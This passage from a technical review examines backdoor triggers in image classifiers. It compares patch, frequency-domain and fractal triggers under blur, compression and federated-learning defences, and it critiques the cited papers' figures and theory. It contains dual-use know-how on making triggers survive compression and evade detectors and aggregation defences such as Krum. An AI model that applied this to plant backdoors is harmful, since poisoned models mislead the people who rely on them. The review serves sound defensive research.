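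| Processing | Patch | FTrojan | FIBA | DUBA | LADDER | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.78% | 99.82% | 97.60% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 92.02% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels | 15.11% | 6.47% | 94.48% | 6.31% | 95.17% | 66.17% |
| Gaussian blur, 5 pixels | 6.88% | 3.25% | 93.71% | 3.44% | 94.33% | 39.81% |
| Wiener filter, 3 pixels | 88.11% | 10.54% | 95.17% | 53.42% | 94.83% | 69.53% |
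| Wiener filter, 5 pixels | 96.43% | 5.28% | 94.79% | 92.40% | 92.65% | 52.18% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 97.27% | 74.83% | 44.19% | 95.15% | 91.94% | 81.14% |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 91.76% | 75.52% | 38.67% | 99.46% | 83.32% | 82.08% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 97.85% | 9.36% | 82.18% | 11.18% | 89.86% | 88.98% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 92.59% | 8.58% | 38.67% | 8.80% | 79.79% | 78.84% |

The JPEG rows match the arithmetic. FTrojan stops working even at quality 90, LADDER's low-frequency trigger loses some reliability, and the patch loses the least. Qiao and colleagues measured almost the same result for LFBA, the other low-frequency trigger, with success rates of 89.75% at quality 90 and 75.93% at quality 50.

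The patch's failure under Gaussian blur is more surprising. Most of a white block's energy is at low frequencies, and the light blur described above keeps over three quarters of the block's added brightness inside its original outline. A network that had learned to detect a bright area in the corner should still respond. This network seems to have learned the sharp outline instead, much as the other networks had learned an exact position. The preprint of Liu and colleagues' paper shows spectra in which the patch's pattern survives JPEG compression but not the Gaussian filter.

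A Wiener filter also smooths the image, but it smooths flat areas more than high-contrast ones. This probably explains why it removes a faint texture but preserves a patch with hard edges.

Liu and colleagues report average success rates across the table of 90.23% for LADDER and 73.25% for the patch. The ranking reverses without the two Gaussian blurs, with the patch averaging 94.0% and LADDER 88.7%. An attacker would do better with a patch if they expected compression and changes in lighting, but with a low-frequency trigger if they expected blur.

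DUBA's results give little support to the idea that using several scales makes a trigger durable. It had the same weaknesses as FTrojan under Gaussian blur and JPEG compression, presumably because it inserts fine detail at both of its wavelet levels. The comparison did not include a fractal trigger.

Some of the figures may be unreliable. FIBA's success rate and clean accuracy at JPEG quality 50 are identical to those at brightness × 1.5, which looks like a copying error. For the patch under the Wiener filter, the table has 88.11% and 96.43%, but Qiao and colleagues report 96.02% and 90.81%, even though the two papers agree on every other patch result they share. The brightness rows are also odd, since making an image 10% brighter should not lower a network's clean accuracy by eleven points.

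A stronger trigger can offset some of what filtering removes. Yue and colleagues tested their frequency-domain trigger, whose squared error is nearly fifty times FTrojan's, against four filters. It succeeded on 86.1% of images after a Gaussian filter, 79.2% after a mean filter, 88.7% after a median filter and 93.5% after a filter based on matrix decomposition. Clean accuracy fell to between 52% and 77%, so a defender would lose a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in the attack's success. It isn't clear how much of this durability comes from the trigger's strength and how much from its frequencies.

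### Blur and noise on visible objects

Xiang and colleagues blurred images for a different reason, to test whether a change in the prediction after a mild blur would reveal a triggered image. Their triggers were visible objects, in most cases placed at varied positions. With a two-pixel averaging filter, the prediction changed for 87.4% of images with a butterfly trigger and 20.3% of clean images. When the trigger was a tennis ball on photographs of pets, it changed for 4.0% of triggered images and 12.0% of clean ones.

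They conclude that blurring does not reliably expose visible triggers, which is true across all nine of their attacks. But the butterfly result also shows that varying a trigger's position in training does not protect it against blur. The tennis ball may have survived blurring better because the pet photographs are larger, so a two-pixel filter removes less of the object.

They also damaged the objects before pasting them into test images. Success rates were between 62% and 98% after adding noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the full brightness range, between 40% and 96% after cropping the object to 64% of its size, and between 21% and 73% after cropping it to 36%. A patch can therefore still work after losing a large part, though how much it can lose depends on the object.

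### Training a network to expect compression

Attackers who control training can make a network respond to compressed triggers. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes such an attack with three triggers: a noise pattern, a logo reading "TEST", and a pattern from an earlier attack called TrojanNN. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed close to its uncompressed level at any JPEG quality above 30. On a set of face photographs, it stayed above 80% at quality above 50. Below that, only the noise pattern performed badly, as expected from the rounding argument, because noise has far more of its energy at high frequencies than a logo does.

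*BadDet+* (2026) reports a related result for object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Compressing test images reduced the success of its attack only modestly but substantially lowered the detectors' accuracy on clean images.

### Processing images before training

Most of the tests so far changed images after the network had learned the trigger at full strength. Processing the training images can stop the backdoor from forming, but it can also let the network learn whatever version of the trigger survives. That version then works on test images processed the same way.

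FTrojan's designers filtered only the training data, according to Wang and colleagues. Besides the Gaussian and BM3D filters discussed earlier, they tried a three-pixel Wiener filter, which limited attack success to 3.54% on traffic signs and 9.16% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 16.88 points. Part of that loss may come from training on smoothed images but testing on sharp ones. A defender who filtered both sets would probably lose less accuracy.

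Researchers sometimes confuse filtering test images with filtering training data. Qiao and colleagues report that FTrojan succeeded on 15.84% and 19.33% of CIFAR-10 test images after BM3D filtering at two strengths. The original FTrojan paper gives the same two figures for filtered training data, so Qiao and colleagues probably did not measure them independently.

Li, Chen and Chen, a different team from the one that moved the patches, studied compression as an ordinary part of storing and sending a dataset. They compressed both poisoned and clean training images, and appear to have used the same codec (software that compresses and restores images) on the test images. Their main codec was Mbt-2018, a neural network trained to compress images. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10.

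| Attack | Poisoning rate | Mbt-2018, ResNet-18 | JPEG, ResNet-18 | JPEG 2000, ResNet-18 | Mbt-2018, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 5% | 12.53% | 10.82% | 12.35% | 10.71% |
| BppAttack | 20% | 44.17% | 43.92% | 48.27% | 13.07% |
| WaNet | 10% | 77.58% | 73.29% | 75.09% | 16.74% |

FTrojan's success rate falls almost to chance with every codec. JPEG 2000 uses wavelets instead of 8×8 cosine blocks, and Mbt-2018 uses neither, so the failure does not depend on the details of JPEG's rounding. Codecs save space by discarding faint fine detail, whatever method they use.

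WaNet's warp seems to survive compression much better with a ResNet-18. It moves edges slightly without adding a fine texture, and codecs are designed to preserve edges. But the different poisoning rates complicate the comparison, and with MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, WaNet did hardly better than FTrojan. The trigger must still be present in those compressed images, so the smaller network apparently could not learn it.

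Compression with Mbt-2018 disabled FTrojan less completely outside CIFAR-10. Against a ResNet-18, the attack still succeeded on 30.61% of traffic signs and 31.16% of celebrity faces.

This setting also reduces accuracy on clean images less than filtering test images alone. A clean ResNet-18 reached 91.74% on CIFAR-10 when both training and test images were JPEG-compressed. In Liu and colleagues' study, compressing only the test images lowered a network's accuracy from 92.02% to 88.98% at quality 90 and to 78.84% at quality 50. The two studies differ in other ways, but a network trained on compressed images should classify them more accurately.

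Even attacks that use compression as their trigger can fail under compression. Two earlier attacks marked poisoned images by compressing only those images. When Li, Chen and Chen compressed all images, the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10 were 23.20% and 27.10%, because the clean images then had compression artifacts too. For one of the attacks, they did not reproduce the original joint training of codec and classifier, so that result applies only to their own setup.

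### When the attacker controls the encoder

Li, Chen and Chen then restored the failed triggers by assuming that the attacker also controls how the poisoned images are compressed. FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 rose from 12.53% to 94.91%. This attacker is stronger than one who only supplies images, since the files have to reach the victim without anyone compressing them again.

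A second JPEG compression undid most of the gain. On traffic signs, the restored FTrojan's success rate fell from 89.34% to 10.83% at quality 50, 17.87% at quality 75 and 25.56% at quality 90. At quality 75, clean accuracy also fell, from 97.43% to 93.08%. Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, which would make this attack unreliable for images that pass through them.

Optimising a trigger for one codec may not help with another. Li, Chen and Chen optimised a different, correctly labelled trigger for one neural codec, and its success rate on traffic signs rose from 23.54% to 67.53%. With a second neural codec, the same trigger's success rate was 11.07%.

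The two compression-grid triggers from the spectral test were more successful. Both the coarse 2×2 version and the finer 8×8 version succeeded on all traffic signs before further processing.

| Further processing, traffic signs | 2×2 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG again, quality 90 | 97.08% | 96.57% |
| JPEG again, quality 75 | 95.65% | 88.87% |
| JPEG again, quality 50 | 79.59% | 73.27% |
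| Gaussian blur of training images, 3 pixels | 100% | 93.87% |
| Gaussian blur of training images, 7 pixels | 96.21% | 80.73% |

This test isolates the effect of scale better than most, because the two triggers differ only in the size of their squares. The coarser trigger survived better in every row, but a matched spectral detector also found it more easily. Varying the scale across the training set did not make the backdoor more durable. When each poisoned image received one of three patterns at random, two of them the grids, success after recompression at quality 75 fell to 85.32%, lower than with any of the three patterns alone.

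## Simulated federated learning with fractal triggers

Wang, Shen and Lam's Koch-curve paper and its structure-aware follow-up both test fractal triggers in simulated federated learning. A server holds the shared network and, in each round, sends its current weights to some of the participants, known as clients. Each client trains the network on its own images and returns an update, which lists how far each weight moved. The server averages the updates and applies the result:

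$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{i\in S_t}\gamma_i\,\Delta w_i$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights in round $t$, $S_t$ for the clients taking part, $\Delta w_i$ for client $i$'s update and $\gamma_i$ for its share of the average.

Suppose 100 towns train the traffic sign classifier this way, ten in each round, and an attacker controls ten of the towns. The server never sees a photograph, so nobody can search the data for stop signs labelled "speed limit". But the attacker's influence is limited. If the server weights the towns equally, a single attacking town contributes a tenth of the average in its round. If the server picks towns at random, about a third of the rounds include no attacking town.

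### Splitting a trigger among clients

An attacker with several clients can train them all on the same trigger or give each one a different piece. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the split version, in which each client plants one piece and the attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole trigger. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), for example, cuts a 10×10 white square into four 5×5 squares.

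Xie and colleagues reported that a split trigger was stronger, more persistent and harder to detect than a whole trigger planted by one attacker. But Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that this comparison changes the number of attackers as well as the trigger. They added a case in which several attackers all use the whole trigger, and ran 875 simulations with patches. The table gives differences in attack success rate, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attackers could take part for 200 rounds and then left.

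| Comparison | When the attackers left | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Four attackers with the whole patch, against one | +35.5 | +36.0 |
| Four with pieces, against four with the whole patch (pieces close together) | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| Four with pieces, against four with the whole patch (pieces far apart) | +7.1 | +16.6 |

Most of the reported advantage of splitting therefore comes from having more attackers. Splitting itself can help or hurt, depending on where the pieces are.

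Lian and colleagues also tested single pieces. In networks trained on pieces, each piece had become a trigger of its own, and the best one typically succeeded 86% as often as the whole patch, compared with 19% in networks trained on the whole patch. These results suggest that splitting an ordinary trigger weakens it less than both fractal papers assume, at least for a patch in four pieces.

### Persistence after the attackers leave

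In ordinary data poisoning, the network trains on the poisoned images until training ends, but in federated learning, training can continue for hundreds of rounds after the last malicious update. Honest clients have no triggered images, so their updates don't reinforce the backdoor or train the network to ignore the trigger. The backdoor fades as these updates change the weights it depends on.

A high success rate while the attackers are still participating is therefore weak evidence of persistence. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) defines long-term durability as whether the backdoor keeps working after malicious clients stop contributing, and Lian and colleagues use the same test. They reproduced a version of the original split attack in which each attacker sends one amplified update. Immediately afterwards, all the attacks had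 success rates of 90% to 98%. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate for four attackers with pieces was 8.5 points higher than for one attacker with the whole patch, but for four attackers with the whole patch it was 22.8 points higher.

How well a backdoor survives honest training also depends on the dataset. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) describes an attack that gives clients overlapping combinations of trigger pieces. According to Lian and colleagues' survey, the attack still succeeded on 99.5% of handwritten digits after 120 honest rounds, but on 79.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 57.8% of traffic signs.

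*STAIN-FL* (2026) identifies intermittent attacks as especially durable, even though their average peak success under ordinary averaging was 56.7%, compared with 77.1% for continuous attacks. The paper also concludes that honest averaging alone cannot remove a backdoor.

Neither fractal paper includes a test of this kind. The structure-aware paper reports "retention", but uses the word to mean attack success under a defence as a fraction of attack success without one.

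### Who has tested fractal triggers?

Lian and colleagues searched three databases up to 5 November 2026, followed citations, and analysed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors in federated learning. Only two of these, the Koch-curve and structure-aware papers, use fractals. Jian Wang and Hong Shen co-wrote both, as well as three other studies on the list. Lian and colleagues identified no independent replication of either fractal experiment, and their own simulations use only patches.

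Other groups have studied frequency-domain triggers in federated learning, including Qiao, Liu and colleagues in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Federated Learning Through Frequency Domain* (2024). Such work can show whether these triggers suit federated learning, but it doesn't test the claims about self-similar shapes.

### The Koch-curve results

Wang, Shen and Lam simulated 100 clients training a ResNet-18. Ten were malicious in the CIFAR-10 experiments and 15 in the ImageNet experiments. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, published in November 2025, and compare the Koch-curve trigger with a split patch on CIFAR-10.

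| | Split patch | Koch curve |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 1,795 | 1,120 |
| Attack success rate | 78.5% | 92.3% |
| Detected by a spectral detector | 35.1% | 12.3% |
| PSNR | 38.2 dB | 44.6 dB |
| SSIM | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Clean accuracy | not reported | not reported |

The lack of clean-accuracy results is a serious gap, because an attack that damaged the network's ordinary performance would be easy to notice and of little use.

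The number of poisoned images is also uncertain. The table lists 92.3% success with 1,120 images, but elsewhere Wang, Shen and Lam say that 1,120 images were enough for 90% and that 92.3% took 1,250. Their fitted curve, success = 1 − e^(−0.0021N), gives 90.5% at 1,120 images and 92.8% at 1,250, so the table probably combines the success rate from one setting with the image count from another. On ImageNet, they report 89.7% success with 8,400 poisoned images and say that the split patch needed 13,200.

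The detector was weak compared with the earlier spectral tests, finding only 35.1% of patches when they found at least 90%. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the 12.3% for the Koch curve is well above the rate for clean images or no different from it. The Koch curve was also fainter than the patch. Its PSNR was 6.4 decibels higher, which means it had less than a quarter of the squared error, and a patch that faint might have been harder to detect too.

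Wang, Shen and Lam report lower detection rates for the Koch curve under four other defences. Neural Cleanse, for example, detected it 14.9% of the time and the patch 41.7% of the time. Neural Cleanse classifies a network as a whole, and they averaged their results over ten runs. One yes-or-no result per run would give only multiples of 10%, so these percentages must count something else, such as results for networks from different rounds.

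### Detection without the added variation

The most informative results come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. In this one, Wang, Shen and Lam left out the random changes to the Koch curve's angles.

| Trigger | Success | Spectral detection |
|---|---|---|
| Split patch | 78.5% | 35.1% |
| Koch curve, no variation | 95.1% | 41.2% |
| Koch curve, simple random variation | 89.3% | 24.7% |
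| Koch curve, full variation | 92.3% | 12.3% |

The unvaried Koch curve was detected more often than the patch, so its fractal shape did not make it stealthier, and the whole reduction in detection came from varying the trigger. Varying the patch slightly from one image to the next might have reduced its detection just as much, but Wang, Shen and Lam did not test this.

This objection doesn't explain the Koch curve's higher success rate, which was highest without variation. But the comparison with the split patch may still be unfair. In the paper's pseudocode, each attacker's "sub-trigger" is a variant of the whole Koch curve, formed from the union of all four of its shrunken copies, with altered angles. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they compared attackers who each had a complete fractal with attackers who each had only part of a patch.

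The number of pieces could add to the imbalance, because the main comparison divides the trigger into 16 pieces but has only ten malicious clients. If each client planted one piece, as in the original split attack, six pieces never entered the training data. The comparison also lacks the control that Lian and colleagues recommend, in which the same attackers all use the whole patch.

### What fractal dimension can mean in five pixels

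Wang, Shen and Lam also varied the fractal dimension. Success was 76.4% at a dimension of 1.00, 87.6% at 1.15, 92.3% at the Koch curve's 1.26 and 94.1% at 1.38. They say that moving 0.1 away from 1.26 lowers success by 15% to 20%, but in their results it was less than five points lower at 1.15 and slightly higher at 1.38.

These differences probably have little to do with self-similarity, because the trigger is at most five pixels wide on CIFAR-10, too small for the shape to repeat at several sizes. Suppose the curve is five pixels wide and has four equal segments, and its fractal dimension was changed by adjusting the angle of the bump. The bump would be 1.1 pixels high at a dimension of 1.15, 1.4 at 1.26 and 1.7 at 1.38. After resizing, the triggers would be blurred marks of slightly different heights.

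It is also unclear why the row for a dimension of 1.00 has the same detection rate (35.1%) and the same measure of statistical difference from clean images (0.0306) as the split patch, since a line and a patch are different triggers. Wang, Shen and Lam may have copied the patch's values as a baseline, but the success rates don't match.

### Errors in the theory of strength

Wang, Shen and Lam offer a mathematical explanation for why a part of a Koch curve should stay strong. They define a trigger's strength S as the average change it causes in the network's features. If an attacker divides a patch into n pieces, they argue, each piece has a strength of at most

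$$\frac{S}{n^{0.8}}$$

The exponent is an empirical estimate. The derivation replaces one piece at full brightness with the whole patch at 1/n of that brightness, and a network can respond very differently to the two.

For a part of a fractal with dimension D, they derive a strength of

$$\frac{S}{n}\,\psi(D),\qquad \psi(D)=e^{-(2-D)/2}$$

They call ψ the coherence factor and give its value for the Koch curve as about 0.95. The formula actually gives $e^{-0.37}$, or 0.69.

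With 16 parts, a piece of the patch can have up to 10.9% of the whole patch's strength, while a part of the Koch curve has 4.3% of the whole curve's. Even with a coherence factor of 0.95, the fractal part would have 5.9%. The 10.9% is an upper limit, so a real piece of the patch could be weaker, but the theorem doesn't prove that a fractal part is stronger. The factor of 1/n also doesn't depend on fractal geometry, since each piece of a straight line cut into 16 equal pieces is a sixteenth of the line.

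They then use a different formula for the fractal part, $S\,n^{-0.8/D}\,\psi$, to predict how many poisoned images each attack needs. The predicted ratio of images for the Koch curve to images for the patch is

$$\frac{N_{\text{Koch}}}{N_{\text{patch}}}=\frac{n^{-0.8(1-1/D)}}{\psi(D)}$$

Treating ψ as 1, with n = 16, gives a ratio of 0.63, close to the 62.4% in their experiment. They describe this as a 62.4% reduction, but using 62.4% as many images is a 37.6% reduction. With ψ at 0.69, the ratio is 0.91, so the theory predicts a reduction of about 9%.

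They also express the advantage of a fractal part as $16^{0.22}$, which they evaluate as 2.3, but the correct value is 1.84. Their formula gives an exponent of 0.17, which lowers the advantage to 1.58 before the coherence factor. Yet their table of results for different dimensions lists exactly 2.30 for the Koch curve. It isn't clear whether they measured or calculated that number, but the theory it supposedly confirms doesn't predict it.

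### Errors in the theory of stealth

The argument for spectral stealth treats the varying angles as random shifts in phase. Such a shift multiplies a coefficient $c_k$ by $e^{ik\Delta\theta}$, a number of size one. The power of the component therefore stays the same:

$$|c_k\,e^{ik\Delta\theta}|^2=|c_k|^2$$

Wang, Shen and Lam instead conclude that the average power falls by a factor of $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the angle. That factor applies if one averages the shifted coefficients before measuring the power. A detector that looked for a constant pattern in the average of many triggered images would find a weaker signal, but one that measured each image's power separately would find the same power as before. The variation might still have defeated their detector, because a changing pattern is harder to learn than a fixed one.

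They also claim that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between triggered and clean images, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, is at most 0.025. Pinsker's inequality can't guarantee this because it gives a lower limit on the divergence, based on another measure of how much the distributions differ.

The paper's numerical limit on divergence is also too high to guarantee much about detection on CIFAR-10. With the paper's parameters, the limit is half the number of input values multiplied by 0.05², which equals 0.025 for an image with 20 input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (one per pixel and colour), which raises the limit to 3.84. The reported divergence, 0.018, is below both limits.

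These mistakes don't invalidate the measured success rates, but they remove the theoretical reason to expect the results to generalise beyond the settings in the simulation. Wang, Shen and Lam themselves found that settings chosen for CIFAR-10 worked only 78.4% as well on ImageNet.

### Replacing the fractal with a static trigger

The structure-aware paper, from March 2026, contains a more direct comparison. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced the fractal in their attack with a static trigger and kept the rest of the method. These are the results for a ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

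| | Fractal | Static trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| Detection rate | 18.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity to honest updates | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The detection rate is for the clients' updates, which a server can see. The similarity score measures how closely malicious and honest updates point in the same direction. The clean accuracies are nearly equal, so the fractal trigger's advantage did not come with a loss of ordinary performance.

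This is the strongest experimental evidence for fractal triggers, but it has weaknesses. The paper does not specify the static trigger's size, position or strength, and it reports single figures with no measure of spread. The rest of the attack also favours the fractal, because it prioritises clients whose networks respond more to the fractal than to a static trigger. Swapping in a static trigger without changing that priority puts the static trigger at a disadvantage.

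Without client selection, success fell to 68.3%, a larger drop than from replacing the fractal trigger. An attacker who could not obtain the preferred clients would lose much of the reported performance.

Wang and colleagues also say they tested frequency-domain stealth with Spectral Signatures, but that defence examines a network's learned features. Any low detection rates it produced are not evidence that a detector of image frequencies would miss the fractal trigger.

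Another problem is that the paper's conclusion describes a different attack, FDBA, which builds triggers from the edges of objects and has a reported success rate of 94.5% on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues list FDBA as a separate paper by the same group. The mix-up suggests that nobody checked the manuscript carefully, though it doesn't show that the fractal experiments are wrong.

### Blurred copies are one filter

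Wang and colleagues build their fractal trigger by blurring a template δ by several different amounts and adding the results. They describe this as multi-scale synthesis:

$$\delta_{\text{fractal}}=\sum_k a_k\,(G_k*\delta)$$

Here $G_k$ is a Gaussian blur of a particular width, $a_k$ is its weight and the star denotes filtering. Because filtering is linear, the sum is the same as filtering the template once:

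$$\delta_{\text{fractal}}=\Big(\sum_k a_k\,G_k\Big)*\delta$$

This single filter multiplies each of the template's frequencies by some number, so it can strengthen or weaken frequencies already in the template but cannot add new ones. For example, if the attacker averages two blurs with standard deviations of one and two pixels, the result is a smoother version of the template that keeps 83% of the amplitude of waves 16 pixels long and 15% of the amplitude of waves four pixels long.

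Any multi-scale structure must therefore come from the original fractal. Adding the trigger in the frequency domain doesn't create any either, because the transform is also linear and the operation is equivalent to adding a filtered pattern to the pixels.

Smoothing could still make the trigger harder to detect, because a thin Koch line has more high-frequency content than photographs do and blurring removes some of it. But blurring would do the same to a square, so a fair test of fractal structure would apply the same filter to both templates and give them equal energy.

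### Does the network's design matter?

With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the fractal attack succeeded on only 76.0% of images with a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of about 12% to reach 85% success on the transformer, compared with 5% on a ResNet-18 or a DenseNet-121, whose layers each receive the outputs of several earlier ones. They attribute the difference to the number of paths a signal can take through the network.

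To measure this, they define a compatibility ratio. They start with a network's sensitivity to a trigger δ, which adds up how steeply each layer's output $f^{(l)}$ changes as the trigger changes, with a weight $\alpha_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{sensitivity}(\delta)=\sum_l \alpha_l\left\|\frac{\partial f^{(l)}(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta}\right\|$$

The compatibility ratio is the sensitivity to the fractal divided by the sensitivity to a static trigger. A value above 1 should mean that the network responds more strongly to the fractal.

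The definition doesn't quite measure that, because a derivative describes the effect of a further small change, which can differ from the effect of the trigger itself. For a network with a single linear layer, whose output is Wx, the derivative is W for every trigger. The ratio is therefore always 1, even if the fractal trigger changes the output a lot and the static trigger doesn't change it at all. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues estimate the ratio from how much each trigger changes the training gradient, which is a third quantity.

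Across network designs on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the ratio and attack success was 0.91. It seems to cover five designs, the four from the main experiments and a shallow convolutional network. With five data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.99, so the relationship could be strong or quite weak.

Part of the correlation may come from the attack's design, because the attack strengthens the trigger for clients with higher ratios. If those clients' networks learn the backdoor more reliably, the stronger trigger could be the reason.

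The poor results on some networks may be due to the triggers' faintness rather than their fractal structure. In the earlier centralised experiments, faint triggers without any fractal structure also worked better on networks with shortcuts than on a VGG when few images were poisoned. To show that network design matters specifically for fractals, Wang and colleagues would need to compare equally faint fractal and non-fractal triggers on every network.

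*DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) tested a frequency-domain trigger that also gave uneven results across designs. The tests used personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps some parts of the network for itself, and ten of the 100 clients were malicious. The trigger lowers an image's zero-frequency component, which sets its overall brightness, and adds random noise at other frequencies. An adaptive version adjusts the noise to the image.

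| CIFAR-10 | BadNets patch | Basic frequency trigger | Adaptive frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, ResNet-10 | 94.9% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| Success after repair, ResNet-10 | 9.5% | 88.8% | 66.4% |
| Success after repair, VGG-16 | 58.6% | 75.1% | 90.3% |

Before repair, the differences between the triggers were similar in size to the standard deviations, which were two to five points. On the same network, clean accuracy was 81.5% with the patch, 81.6% with the basic trigger and 82.2% with the adaptive one. The repair method, I-BAU, retrains a network to resist patterns that could activate a backdoor, and it removed the patch much more effectively than either frequency-domain trigger. But the order of the two frequency-domain triggers reversed between networks, so the network's design affected these triggers as well as the patch.

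Birhan and colleagues' results, which come from outside the group behind the fractal papers, also support the use of frequency-domain triggers in federated learning. However, they measured whether the backdoor survived repair, so their results don't show how long it would last if the malicious clients simply left.

### Aggregation defences and privacy noise

A server can't inspect the clients' images, but it can reject or limit suspicious updates. Krum, for example, selects updates that are close to the others. Wang and colleagues report that their fractal attack kept more of its success under Krum than the attacks they compared it with, which they attribute to its updates being more similar to honest ones.

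Lian and colleagues' patch experiments suggest that splitting alone doesn't provide this advantage. On CIFAR-10, when attackers used the whole patch, a version of Krum that keeps several updates accepted 5.2% of malicious updates, and the backdoor succeeded on 9.4% of images. When they used pieces, those figures fell to 3.6% and 3.0%. If the fractal attack passes such filters more easily, the reason must be its trigger, its strength or its choice of clients.

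The server limits the size of each update and adds random noise to make it harder to learn anything about one client's data. This privacy noise can also drown out a small malicious contribution. Wang and colleagues tested three noise levels with a ResNet-18.

| Noise level | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.2% |
| 0.05 | 70.1% |
| 0.10 | 58.7% |
| 0.20 | 37.8% |

The strongest noise removed more than half of the attack's success. Wang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy at these noise levels, so a server operator couldn't tell from the table whether the protected model would still be accurate enough to use. In Lian and colleagues' simulations, limiting updates and adding noise that lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point still left the whole patch working on 71.5% of CIFAR-10 images and the split patch on 60.7%.
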